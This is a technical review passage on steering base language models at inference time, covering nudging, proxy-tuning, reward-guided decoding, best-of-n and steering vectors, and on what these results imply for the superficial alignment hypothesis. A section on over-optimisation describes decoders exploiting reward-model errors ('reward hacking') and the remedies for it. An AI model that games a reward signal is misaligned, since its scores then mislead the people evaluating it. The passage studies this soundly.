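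Nudging scored much higher on average than a fixed prompt, largely because the prompted model did so badly on the puzzles. On GSM8K, the prompt brought the base model within about a point of the tuned model, and on MMLU and ARC-Challenge the prompted model scored highest of the three. These results support the hypothesis more directly than nudging does, at least for Llama-2, because the base model generated every word of the answers.

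The prompt did not work for every family. It made OLMo treat harmless questions as unsafe and refuse them, which cut its average to 16.2 per cent, well below its score with no examples. GPT-4o rated answers to open-ended requests from 1 to 5. On these, prompting scored slightly higher than nudging for Llama-2 (4.39 against 4.24) and Gemma-2 (4.45 against 4.41), and slightly lower for OLMo.

In a smaller test with 200 questions from each benchmark, nudging also outscored proxy-tuning in all three model families, by 58.0 to 53.2 for Llama-2, 70.9 to 61.2 for Gemma-2 and 42.0 to 36.3 for OLMo. However, the test limited proxy-tuning to tokens among the 100 most probable for all three models. More than half of the Gemma-2 difference came from the last-letter puzzle, and proxy-tuning was ahead on all three sets of arithmetic problems. The comparison therefore doesn't clearly show that inserting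 words works better than adjusting probabilities.

Nudging's speed advantage over proxy-tuning depends on how the models are run. When Fei and colleagues ran them through a remote interface that reprocessed the text at every call, 100 GSM8K problems took 286 seconds with nudging and 5,330 with proxy-tuning. Liu and colleagues measured a much smaller slowdown from proxy-tuning when the models ran locally and stored their earlier computations. With stored computations, nudging added about 15 per cent to the running time of the 70-billion-parameter base model.

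### Llama-3 and other failures

Nudging fails on some instructions. Asked for a sentence of praise in which every word starts with Y, the Llama-2 70B base model partly followed the instruction, writing "You are a young, yummy, yogic, yodeling" and then a long run of "yawning". With nudging, both Llama-2 and Gemma-2 wrote "You are a helpful assistant", repeating a line from the prompt. The OLMo base model had low confidence at every token, so the tuned model guiding it wrote the entire answer, and it failed too. Fei and colleagues leave open how well nudging handles complex instructions, such as those with several sub-tasks or a long text to search.

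The appendix on Llama-3 presents a more serious difficulty for the hypothesis. Llama-3 8B Instruct nudged the 70B base model on the same 11 benchmarks, with these results:

| | Base alone | Guide alone | Nudged | Directly tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 39.7 | 73.3 | 68.5 | 82.8 |
| Sports questions | 48.4 | 68.7 | 50.4 | 81.6 |
| MMLU | 57.9 | 64.9 | 66.2 | 78.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 89.6 | 82.7 | 84.3 | 93.2 |
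| Last-letter puzzle | 34.0 | 21.3 | 42.0 | 2.7 |
| Average of all 11 | 52.9 | 67.3 | 65.5 | 73.8 |

The large base model, nudged by the 8-billion-parameter guide, did worse than the guide alone on eight of the 11 benchmarks. It did better on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, by less than two points each, and on the last-letter puzzle.

Fei and colleagues attribute this to Meta's tuning of Llama-3 to strengthen specific skills such as mathematics, coding and reasoning. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Llama-3 8B Instruct scored 51.9 per cent with no examples, while the 70B base model scored 41.4 per cent with several. The examples should have made the expected format clear, so format probably doesn't fully explain the base model's lower score. Nudging works best when the base model is more capable than the tuned one, which newer tuning has made less common. This problem is greater with models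 trained by reinforcement learning to reason.

### Other ways to divide the writing

Several later methods also switch between models or insert words during an answer. *Well Begun is Half Done* (2025) has a small tuned model draft the opening and a large base model write the rest. The large model takes over once the probability it assigns to the drafted tokens, averaged over a short window, is high enough. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* inserts words where the model is uncertain, as nudging does, but derives them from a reward model instead of a tuned chat model.

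Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, used nudging to study how tuning makes a model's output more predictable. They measure this with the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. For an answer $Y$ of $N$ tokens to a prompt $x$, it is

$$B = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N} H(Y \mid x)\right)$$

where $H$ is the entropy, or total uncertainty, of the model's distribution over answers. For the single step in the France example, the base model's branching factor is 2.3, although three tokens are possible, because they are not equally likely. Tuning typically reduced the factor by two to five times, and at the start of an answer sometimes from about 12 to 1.2.

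When Llama-3 8B Instruct nudged the 70B base model, it made most of its insertions early, and the branching factor then dropped. Yang and colleagues infer that a few stylistic words can lead a base model to predictable continuations it had already learned in pretraining. However, they also found that the branching factor tends to fall as any answer grows longer, even after a prompt of random characters, so some of the drop would probably have happened without the 8B model. The 8B model's own ability may also have contributed despite its small size, because it beat the 70B base model on most of the 11 benchmarks.

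*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the base model's uncertainty in the opposite way. To make a tuned model's answers more varied, the base model writes the next word when its top choice has a low probability. Otherwise the tuned model, which is the same size, writes it. In the best version, the tuned model also writes whenever its own first choice is punctuation or formatting.

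When the Llama-3 8B base model answered the same prompt ten times, its answers had about 8.1 distinct meanings on average, compared with 2.6 for the tuned version. But a reward model rated the tuned model's answers far higher. In a later comparison, the reward model rated the mixed and tuned systems' answers about equally, but human raters scored the mixed system's answers 4.04 out of 5 for quality and the tuned system's 2.83.

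The base model wrote the largest share near the start of these answers, which is where nudging inserts most of the guide's words. The two methods give uncertain positions to different models, yet both can produce good text. A base model's uncertainty therefore seems to mark places where several continuations are possible, and some of those places may not need a tuned model's choice. Wang and colleagues also tried switching between models at random, which came close to their best method overall but produced less variety in meaning. Testing nudging with the guide's words at random positions would help show how much its success depends on where the guide intervenes.

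## Can a reward model steer a base model instead?

A reward model, which scores responses but writes no text, can replace the small tuned guide. In most designs the base model supplies every candidate and the reward model only affects which one the decoder keeps, so success shows that the base model could already produce good responses. But choosing between candidates can require knowledge, and most experiments have steered models already fine-tuned on demonstrations. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, also steered a true base model. Its score rose, but stayed below that of the same model fine-tuned on demonstrations.

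### Tilting by a reward

Reward-guided decoding aims at the tilted distribution from which Mitchell and colleagues derived emulated fine-tuning, except that the reward $r$ now comes from a separate model. Tilting multiplies the base model's probability for each response by $e^{wr}$ and then normalises. The weight $w$ sets the strength of the steering and equals $1/\beta$ in the earlier notation. Suppose that a base model has three possible responses to a prompt and that $w = 1$:

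| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Base probability times $e^{\text{reward}}$ | 0.60 | 0.82 | 2.01 |
| Tilted probability | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.59 |

The least likely response becomes the most likely. The average reward rises from 0.6 to 2.0, and the tilted distribution has a KL divergence of 0.77 from the original.

The same arithmetic applies when the options are single tokens. A token with a base probability of 0.0001 would need a reward of about 8.7 to match the first option's untilted weight of 0.6, and about 9.9 to match the third option's tilted weight. Tripling $w$ would lower the first of these rewards to 2.9, but it would also triple the effect of any reward error on the exponent.

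When a reward model learns from a comparison between a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, training maximises

$$\log \sigma\left(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the two rewards matters. A reward of 5 therefore means nothing by itself, and scores from different reward models are not comparable.

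### Choosing among complete responses

The simplest design is best-of-n sampling, in which the base model writes $n$ responses and the decoder returns the one with the highest reward. If the base model gives a response with probability $p$, the chance that it appears among the samples is $1-(1-p)^n$. The third response in the example appears in 34 per cent of batches of four and in nearly all batches of 64. A response with a probability of 0.0001 appears in only 0.6 per cent of batches of 64, and the decoder needs about 6,900 samples for an even chance of including it.

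Best-of-n does not sample from the tilted distribution. With 64 samples, it would return the third response 99.9 per cent of the time, instead of 59. Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, use a gentler version called soft best-of-n, which picks one of the samples at random with probability proportional to $e^{wr}$. They give a bound, due to earlier work, on how far the resulting distribution $\pi_n$ can be from the tilted distribution $\pi^*$:

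$$D_{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_n) \le \log\left(1 + \frac{\text{Var}\left[e^{wr}\right]}{n\, \mathbb{E}\left[e^{wr}\right]^2}\right)$$

The variance and the average are over the base model's own responses. In the example, the bound is 0.51 for four samples and 0.04 for 64. Adding a fourth response with a base probability of 0.0001 and a reward of 9.9 raises the bound for 64 samples to 3.1. This response should be about as common as the third after tilting, but the sampler hardly ever draws it.

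Rejection sampling draws one response at a time and accepts it with probability $e^{wr}$ divided by the largest possible value of $e^{wr}$. This gives the exact tilted distribution, but it takes about six draws per accepted response in the three-response example and far more when the best response is rare.

### Scoring each candidate token

Khanov and colleagues apply the reward while the model writes. Their method, ARGS (Alignment as Reward-Guided Search), repeats these steps:

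1. The language model reads the text so far and proposes its $k$ most likely next tokens.
2. The reward model scores the text so far with each of these tokens appended.
3. The decoder adds $w$ times the reward to the language model's own score for the token.
4. It takes the token with the highest total, or samples one by applying the softmax to the totals.

If the language model's score is a logit, sampling in step 4 follows the tilted distribution for a single token, with the reward of the unfinished text replacing the reward of the whole response. Restricting the choice to $k$ tokens keeps the text close to what the language model could have written on its own, as the safeguard in DExperts does.

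Only the reward model needs training, but each new token takes one pass through the language model and $k$ through the reward model. With ten candidates and a small reward model, ARGS took 1.9 times as long as greedy decoding for a 2.7-billion-parameter model. Reward-augmented decoding (Deng and Raffel, 2023) also scores candidate tokens. Khanov and colleagues write that its reward model processes text only from left to right and is trained with a squared-error loss accumulated over the response, instead of on pairwise comparisons.

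### Why half-written answers are hard to score

A reward model trained on finished responses has to extrapolate when it scores a fragment. Suppose an answer to the question about the capital of France could open with "The" or "Paris". The reward model may score "Paris" higher because it already answers the question, while "The" alone is useless. But suppose the base model turns "The" into a good answer 80 per cent of the time and "Paris" only 50 per cent of the time, because it sometimes continues "Paris" into a list of Paris hotels. If a good answer scores 3 and a bad one 0, the expected final reward is 2.4 after "The" and 1.5 after "Paris".

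A value function estimates this expected final reward:

$$V(x, y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) \mid x, y_{\le t}\right]$$

Here $y_{\le t}$ is the response up to token $t$, and the average is over the ways a given model might finish it. The method known as controlled decoding trains a separate model, or prefix scorer, to predict $V$. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance*, train theirs in two stages. They first fit an ordinary reward model to preference pairs. Then they take complete responses, cut them off at every position, and train the prefix scorer to minimise

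$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_t \left(V_\theta(x, y_{\le t}) - r(x,y)\right)^2$$

The same opening can lead to responses with different rewards, and predicting the average reward minimizes the squared error. The prefix scorer therefore learns the expected reward, at least for responses like those in its training data, but a base model might finish the same openings differently.

Even a perfect value function does not reproduce the tilted distribution exactly. The tilted distribution weights each opening by the average of $e^{wr}$ over its continuations, whereas decoding with a value function weights it by $e^{w\bar{r}}$, where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward. In the example, exact tilting multiplies the odds of "The" against "Paris" by 1.5, while decoding with the value function multiplies them by 2.5.

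Other designs train the reward model to judge incomplete text directly. Token-level reward models score every token, but *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes them as expensive and unstable to train. Process reward models score each step of a chain of reasoning. Geuter and colleagues use one for mathematics, where a step ends at a blank line, but Li, Wang and colleagues note that developers do not usually design these models for general preferences.

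Liu, Zhou and colleagues explain that the logit offset in proxy-tuning is also a kind of value function. Applied to a partial response, the implicit reward estimates how much the text so far has improved the chances of a high reward. They compared this implicit value function with a trained prefix scorer on two tasks, writing positive film reviews and summarising Reddit posts. The prefix scorer was much better at ranking chunks of several tokens. It made little difference when used to adjust single tokens, whereas the implicit function clearly helped with the reviews. Their method uses the implicit function for tokens and the prefix scorer for chunks.

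### Searching segment by segment

Li and colleagues keep the ordinary reward model but choose better places to use it. In cascade reward sampling, the language model writes until its uncertainty about the next token passes a threshold. They treat that point as the end of a unit of meaning. The reward model then scores the whole text so far, and the decoder either keeps the new segment or discards it and generates another. Nudging uses a similar signal to decide where to insert a guide's word.

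A segment passes if the reward reaches a target. If the reward falls short by $d$, the segment passes with probability $e^{-d/\beta}$. At the paper's setting of $\beta = 0.7$, a segment one point short has a 24 per cent chance of passing. The target rises as the response grows, because longer texts tend to earn higher rewards. In the paper's tests, rewards for segments that ended at uncertain tokens were more accurate at identifying the better of two responses than rewards for fixed-length segments, and they predicted the full response's reward more closely.

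They also counted the passes through each model for responses of up to 128 tokens from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model:

| | Language model passes | Reward model passes | Minutes per 100 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 20 responses | 2,560 | 20 | 235 |
| Each token, 40 candidates | 128 | 5,120 | 239 |
| Cascade reward sampling | 833 | 39 | 76 |

Best-of-n discards most of the text it generates, while token-by-token scoring uses nearly all its computation on the reward model. Cascade reward sampling avoids both problems and took about a third as long.

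These designs also differ in how much the reward model can contribute to the response. Best-of-n can multiply the probability of any response by at most $n$, because the language model must produce that response in one of $n$ attempts. ARGS chooses among ten tokens at each of up to 128 positions, so it can reach as many as $10^{128}$ different texts. A good result from best-of-n with a small $n$ is therefore stronger evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis than an equally good result from ARGS.

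### Which models were true base models?

For their main experiment, Khanov and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the preferred responses in a dataset of conversations about helpful and harmless behaviour, which has 112,000 training samples. They built the reward model from the fine-tuned model, and it identified the preferred response in 75 per cent of validation pairs. Guessing would give 50. An appendix repeats the test on the original LLaMA-7B. The average rewards were:

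| | Greedy decoding | ARGS |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, base model | 3.98 | 5.03 |
| LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned on demonstrations | 5.73 | 6.87 |

Steering closed 60 per cent of the gap between the base model and the fine-tuned model under greedy decoding. The steered base model still scored below the fine-tuned model under every decoding method tested, the lowest-scoring of which gave 5.12. The reward model improved the fine-tuned model about as much as it improved the base model, so it did not simply replace what the fine-tuned model had learned from demonstrations.

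On a strict reading, the remaining 40 per cent counts against the hypothesis, because a preference for good style was not enough to bring out the fine-tuned model's behaviour. But the prompts were conversations with labelled turns, which already indicated what sort of text to write, and the shortfall could come from the method. The reward model had to score unfinished text, and a suitable opening may not have been among the base model's ten most likely tokens. The 60 per cent is also uncertain, because the reward model that steered the text also scored it, and Khanov and colleagues had chosen the weight and the number of candidates to maximise its scores.

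They also asked GPT-4 to compare the fine-tuned model's responses to 300 prompts. It rated ARGS as good as or better than greedy decoding in 64 per cent of cases, but only 54 per cent against ordinary sampling from the 40 most likely tokens. These figures count ties in favour of ARGS, so the second is compatible with no improvement. The paper reports no GPT-4 comparison for the base model.

Li and colleagues call their starting models "unaligned", but they list them as Mistral-7B-Instruct and a supervised fine-tuned LLaMA-7B. Both had already learnt to answer requests, so the experiments cannot show whether a reward could get a base model to do so.

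The study of integrated value guidance did include models with only pretraining. Liu and colleagues used 124-million-parameter versions of GPT-2 to steer larger ones of up to 1.5 billion, and their combined method earned a higher reward than best-of-16 sampling or either value function alone. They scored the text with the reward model that had generated the artificial preference data, not the one they trained on those data, so the evaluation is somewhat more independent than that of ARGS. But the task was to write positive film reviews, which is more like the sentiment control in DExperts than like answering questions. For instruction following, they used tuned models and raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 19.5 to 26.5 per cent.

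### What the model can propose

*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, published in 2026, compares several reward-guided methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is also a tuned model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was not used in the steering, rated the helpfulness of the responses.

| | Helpfulness (Gemini score) | ARC-Challenge (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 8.03 | 84.0 | 44.1 |
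| ARGS | 8.12 | 92.0 | 51.4 |
| Rejection sampling | 8.57 | 92.3 | 53.2 |
| Best of 64 | 8.67 | 92.8 | 52.5 |

Choosing among complete responses improved helpfulness far more than choosing tokens did. All three methods also raised accuracy on the two multiple-choice tests by at least seven points, which at first suggests that the model contained more knowledge than its usual answers reflected.

But the reward model may have supplied that knowledge. A model that guessed at random among four options would almost certainly produce the right one at least once in 64 attempts, so a reward model that recognised correct answers could raise the score even if the language model knew none of them. The reward model in this test was about as large as the model it steered. For short answers, the fact that the base model generated the candidates is therefore weak evidence that it had the knowledge. It is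 stronger evidence for a long explanation or a working program, which random guessing would not produce.

Programming problems provide a cleaner test because unit tests can serve as the reward. In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three instruction-tuned models 120 programming problems and measured the share of unit tests that each model's best program passed. Best-of-n used no learned reward model here, so its score shows what the language model could produce on its own in 256 attempts, or 1,024 for Llama-3-8B.

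Their own method, MISVO (Minimally Invasive Steering Vector Optimization), changes the model's proposals. It adds a vector to the network's internal state just before the network computes the logits, with a separate vector for each position in the response. The model first writes a batch of responses with the vectors at zero. The method then adjusts the vectors to make the higher-scoring responses more likely, and repeats the process. With the same number of responses, the pass rates were:

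| | Best-of-n | MISVO |
|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5, 1.2B | 70.3 | 73.9 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 73.9 | 76.1 |
| Llama-3, 8B | 73.3 | 73.3 |

Adjusting the proposals gained at most 3.6 points, and nothing for the largest model. Repeated sampling alone could achieve nearly everything that MISVO did. The same comparison between a base model and its tuned version would help test the hypothesis by showing how many of the tuned model's programs the base model could write given enough attempts.

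*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization* argues that search cannot recover good responses that are rare in the base model's distribution. Its decoder uses the reward model's gradient to calculate which token in the vocabulary would most improve the reward, so it can insert words that are not among the base model's candidates. The base model continues from there, and after several attempts the decoder keeps the version with the highest reward. This may help when none of the base model's candidates are good, but because the inserted words don't come from the base model, a success would be weaker evidence about what it learned in pretraining.

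Geuter and colleagues face the same limit when a small model drafts responses for a large one. They sample from the small model and correct each draft's reward by adding

$$\frac{1}{w}\log\frac{\pi_{\text{large}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{small}}(y \mid x)}$$

which favours drafts that the large model considers more likely. If the corrected reward is too low, the large model writes the next step itself. On mathematics and science benchmarks, the combination was more accurate than soft best-of-n with the small model alone. The models were Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct and Qwen3, so this too was a test on tuned models.

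They prove that the drafts approach the large model's tilted distribution as the number of samples grows, if the small model gives some probability to everything the large one might write. They point out that sampling at a positive temperature always satisfies this condition for responses of limited length, though a response can still be too unlikely to appear in practice. The number of samples the proof requires also grows exponentially with the weight and the largest reward. For rewards of up to 3 and a weight of 1, guaranteeing a divergence below 0.1 takes about 3,800 samples even if the two models are identical. That is a worst case, and the earlier three-response example needs only 26.

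### Over-optimising the reward

A reward model is only an approximation of what people want, and a decoder that searches hard enough for high rewards will also find the reward model's mistakes. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking. One way to detect it is to compare the reward with an independent judge's scores. Li and colleagues did both for Mistral-7B-Instruct:

| | Reward | GPT-4 score, out of 10 |
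|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 5.05 | 7.05 |
| Best-of-n | 7.61 | 7.45 |
| ARGS | 8.85 | 7.57 |
| Cascade reward sampling | 12.49 | 7.65 |

From the unsteered model to best-of-n, the reward rose by 2.6 points and GPT-4's score by 0.4. From ARGS to cascade reward sampling, the reward rose by another 3.6 points, but GPT-4's score rose by less than 0.1. The responses did not get worse, but most of the later increase in reward did not improve them by GPT-4's measure. A claim that steering has matched tuning therefore needs support from a judge other than the reward model used for steering.

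Weak reward models make the problem worse, especially when they score every token. When ARGS steered the fine-tuned LLaMA-7B with a 3-billion-parameter reward model, GPT-4 rated the responses 3.49. The unsteered model scored 5.26 in the main test, so steering probably made the responses worse. Cascade reward sampling scored 5.48 with the same reward model. Li and colleagues also found that ARGS performs worse when the two models tokenize text differently, which might explain part of the drop.

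In the original ARGS experiments, raising the weight too far reduced even the reward that the method was designed to increase. Khanov and colleagues suggest that a high weight favours tokens that raise the reward immediately over those that make a good response as a whole. Responses can be repetitive even at the chosen weight. For a prompt about winter gloves, greedy decoding produced a question about what "winter glove" meant. The ARGS response recommended leather gloves and then praised them repeatedly, calling them durable three times.

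The simplest way to limit reward hacking is to give the reward a moderate weight. Soft best-of-n does this by making a response with a slightly higher reward only slightly more likely to be chosen, and Geuter and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that this method can reduce reward hacking. Another remedy is to penalise divergence from the unsteered model, as preference training does. MISVO uses the variance of a steering vector's changes to the logits to estimate the KL divergence the vector will cause.

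Entesari and colleagues used the 1.2-billion-parameter model to compare several penalties on 100 prompts. They summed the divergence over all positions in text that the unsteered model had written.

| | Best reward found | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| MISVO | 9.60 | 47.5 |
| Steering with no penalty | 9.31 | 162.2 |
| AISP, an earlier steering method | 9.28 | 303.9 |
| Penalty on the length of the vectors | 8.39 | 0.9 |
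| Best of 256 responses | 8.89 | not measured |

Moving further from the original model did not increase the reward. But the differences among the top three are small compared with the variation between prompts. Entesari and colleagues also acknowledge that the same reward model steered and scored the responses, so the table cannot show whether people would have preferred them.

Best-of-n multiplies no response's probability by more than $n$, so its KL divergence from the unsteered model cannot exceed $\log n$, or 5.5 for 256 samples. MISVO's divergence was more than eight times that limit for a reward gain of 0.7, although the comparison is inexact because MISVO's divergence was measured only on the unsteered model's text. Best-of-n would be the fairer test of the hypothesis if it were applied to a true base model and checked by an independent judge, because the reward model can add so little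 to the base model's behavior.

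## Does successful steering show that the tuning was shallow?

A steered model can match a tuned one even when the tuning taught only new facts. Suppose a company trains a small model to recite its customers' telephone numbers. Before training, the model gives each of the ten possible digits a probability of 10 per cent. Afterwards, it gives the correct digit 99 per cent. A large base model that has never seen the numbers also starts at 10 per cent for each digit. Adding the small model's logit offset raises the large model's probability for the correct digit to 99 per cent, about as high as direct training could raise it, even though all the information about the numbers came from the small model's training.

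Successful steering alone is therefore poor evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the formula behind steering holds for any kind of tuning, and if the guide is as large as the base model, the steered model is identical to the guide. The problem also arises in practice in three further proxy-tuning experiments by Liu and colleagues, which used guides trained on code, on single tasks and on recent news.

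### Guides trained on code and on single tasks

The code guide was Code Llama - Python 7B. Meta made it from Llama-2 7B by training on 500 billion tokens, 85 per cent of them from code, and then on another 100 billion, three-quarters of them from Python (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, 2023, *Code Llama*). Liu and colleagues class this as further pretraining, and it would be hard to argue that 600 billion tokens of training taught the model only format.

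For the single-task experiments, they fine-tuned one copy of Llama-2 7B on 88,000 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, and another on 7,500 GSM8K problems. Each guide then steered the larger base models on the task it had trained for:

| | CodexEval | DS-1000 | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B guide alone | 68.9 | 53.6 | 55.8 | 40.6 |
| 13B base | 33.7 | 26.2 | 36.8 | 6.6 |
| 13B steered | 65.7 | 42.8 | 55.9 | 43.9 |
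| 13B tuned | 78.6 | 56.9 | 59.5 | 51.0 |
| 70B base | 62.0 | 43.9 | 45.2 | 9.6 |
| 70B steered | 70.7 | 50.6 | 62.7 | 53.9 |
| 70B tuned | 89.2 | 67.6 | 63.1 | 67.9 |

In CodexEval, the model writes a Python function that fits a description. DS-1000 uses programming questions from Stack Overflow. The score on both is the chance that at least one of ten sampled programs works. TriviaQA requires an exact match with an accepted answer.

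Steering nearly doubled the 13-billion-parameter model's CodexEval score and closed 71 per cent of the gap to the directly tuned model. But the guide's training could account for the whole gain, since the steered model scored 3.2 and 10.8 points lower than its guide on the two programming tests. Closing most of the gap therefore doesn't show that most of the code training was superficial.

The GSM8K guide also imposed its answer format, with four hash symbols before the final number, on nearly every steered solution. The formula can promote a token however unlikely it is under the base model, so a token that appears under steering may have had almost no chance of appearing without it. For example, if the base model gives one token a probability of 90 per cent and another one in a million, an offset of 13.8 in favour of the second makes a greedy decoder choose it.

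### Could the base model already write the programs?

Although the guide's training could explain the gain on CodexEval, the base model may have had much of the ability too. Rozière and colleagues tested the Llama-2 base models on the same problems, under the benchmark's other name, HumanEval, and allowed up to 100 attempts:

| | Solved within 10 attempts | Solved within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
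| Llama-2 7B | 25.2% | 44.4% |
| Llama-2 13B | 34.8% | 61.2% |
| Llama-2 70B | 59.4% | 87.0% |
| Code Llama - Python 7B | 70.3% | 90.6% |

Without steering, the 13-billion-parameter base model given 100 attempts came within five points of its score with steering and ten attempts. Steering may therefore have worked largely by making the model more likely to write programs that it would otherwise have written only occasionally.

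Code training seems to have done more than that for the 7-billion-parameter model. It doubled the share of problems solved within 100 attempts, so the tuned model could solve many problems that the untuned model had failed every time. Training can teach a small model much that a larger one already has. When the small model then steers the larger one, we cannot tell from the score alone whether the small model supplied the programs or only made the larger model's own programs more likely.

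### A guide trained on recent news

Prior knowledge is easier to rule out when the questions concern events after a model's training. Liu and colleagues used a version of GPT-3.5 whose training data reportedly ended in September 2021, and tested it on multiple-choice questions that news sites had published between June 2022 and December 2023. They retrieved ten articles for each question and continued Llama-2 7B's pretraining on them, which raised the small model's accuracy from 28.4 to 37.2 per cent. Steering GPT-3.5 with this model raised its accuracy from 54.2 to 56.5 per cent, a statistically significant gain of about 80 correct answers.

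GPT-3.5 had already been tuned, and some of its knowledge may have been more recent than its reported cut-off. But steering only changed the relative probabilities of the letters A to D, so better formatting cannot explain the gain, which most likely came from the articles.

The gain is small, but it exposes a weakness in two precautions against the guide adding knowledge. The first is to use a guide that is worse at the task than the model it steers. The news guide was 17 points worse than GPT-3.5 and still seems to have added knowledge. The second is to let steering reorder only tokens that already have high probability under the large model. Here steering could promote only letters already among GPT-3.5's five most probable tokens.

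*Training-Free Adaptation of New-Generation LLMs using Legacy Clinical Models* (2026) uses the second precaution in medicine. A new general-purpose model proposes its most likely tokens, and an offset from an older clinical model re-ranks them. The paper starts from the hypothesis that general models already have substantial medical knowledge but little exposure to the practice patterns and style of clinical notes. Good results with this method would not confirm the hypothesis, because re-ranking two likely diagnoses can also add medical knowledge.

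### Looking at the pattern instead of the score

Supporters of the hypothesis can reply that their evidence is the pattern of results. If the guide supplies only style, a larger base model should produce better answers, a guide that is weak at the task should be enough, and the base model should supply the words that carry the content.

TriviaQA shows the first part of this pattern. The same guide steered both models, but the 13-billion-parameter model beat the guide by only 0.1 points, while the 70-billion-parameter model beat it by 6.9 and came within half a point of direct tuning. The guide may have learned some answers from its 88,000 training questions, but since both models used it, the larger model's extra knowledge must have come from its pretraining. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* relies on the same reasoning when it presents steering as a way to separate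 the quality of a base model from that of its tuning.

However, the guide may have contributed more than style even if the steered model outperforms it. In *Apollo* (2024), a small multilingual medical model steered Qwen-7B, and the combination did better than either model alone in French and Spanish but worse than Qwen-7B alone in English. The paper concludes that steering generated "new accurate knowledge". A simpler explanation is that the two models could correctly answer different questions.

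A rough calculation can sometimes rule this out. If steering only solved problems that at least one of the models could solve alone, then

$$\text{steered score} \le \text{base score} + \text{guide score}$$

Fei and colleagues' nudging experiment on GSM8K far exceeds this limit. The separate scores of Gemma-2 27B and its Llama-2 guide add up to 32.2 per cent, but the nudged model scored 65.3 per cent. At least 33 per cent of the problems were therefore ones that neither model had solved alone. The guide had already been tuned to answer such questions, so the unused ability was more likely in the base model. The result on the last-letter puzzle exceeds the limit by even more.

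Proxy-tuning's main GSM8K result does not show that the tuning was shallow. The scores of the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 base model and the chat model that guides it add up to 32.6 per cent, just above the steered model's 32.0. Every problem the steered model solved could therefore be one that at least one of the two models could already solve alone.

The third part of the pattern is easier to check with nudging, where the base model visibly produced most of the facts and reasoning. In proxy-tuning, all three models influence every token, so we can't attribute a date or a line of code to any single model.

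### Does the reply hold for code?

Code is a useful test of the reply because the guide's training was extensive. If steered scores had risen steeply with the size of the base model even after such training, the pattern would be poor evidence of shallow tuning. But they rose only a little on CodexEval, where the larger base model outscored the smaller one by 28.3 points without steering and 5.0 with it. On TriviaQA, the gaps were 8.4 and 6.8, so the larger model kept most of its advantage.

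The code guide was not weak at the task either, since it outscored even the unsteered 70-billion-parameter base model on both programming tests. When it steered that model, the combination scored 1.8 points higher than the guide alone on CodexEval and 3.0 points lower on DS-1000. Neither sign of shallow tuning is present for code, so the reply gives a sensible answer there.

The same pattern appears when the helper is designed to supply knowledge. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Decoder*, trained a small model to imitate a system that looks up similar passages in a specialised collection of text. At each step, the decoding procedure takes a weighted average of the small model's probabilities and the base model's. In one example, where the next word is the surname of the actor Derek Jacobi, the base model gave "Jacobi" a probability of 0.12 per cent and Memory Decoder gave it 68.94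 per cent.

Cao and colleagues combined one 0.5-billion-parameter memory with Qwen2.5 base models of several sizes. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and averaged it over biomedicine, finance and law:

| Base model | Alone | With the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 14.30 | 4.06 |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 5.85 | 3.46 |

Once the memory had supplied the specialised knowledge, a base model 144 times larger improved the predictions only slightly. The code results look similar, which makes it more plausible that the code guide also supplied much of the content.

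Even so, a small gain from a larger base model is only weak evidence that the base model lacked the ability. Llama-2 70B solved 87.0 per cent of the HumanEval problems within 100 attempts, so it could solve many problems that the steered model failed to solve in ten. The steering offset may have overridden some of the base model's better choices. The comparison with direct tuning is also uneven at this size, because Meta trained Code Llama 70B on a trillion tokens, twice as many as the 7-billion-parameter version received before its Python training. Some of the steered model's 18.5-point shortfall on CodexEval could be due to the guide's shorter training.

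### Limiting what the guide can carry

Another way to reduce the ambiguity is to use a guide that cannot store knowledge. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) learns one number for each token in the vocabulary and adds the same numbers to the logits at every step. These numbers could favor "Paris" over "Lyon", but they would do so whatever the question. The method improved formatting and helped the model finish and stop. It improved accuracy only slightly and could not adapt reasoning to the context, which fine-tuning with reinforcement learning still did better.

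Hewitt and colleagues achieved more with their three handwritten rules, but on general requests rather than reasoning tasks. Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose measuring the adaptation of a base model by program length, which would include everything in the guide. A 7-billion-parameter guide takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, while the rules would fit in a short script.

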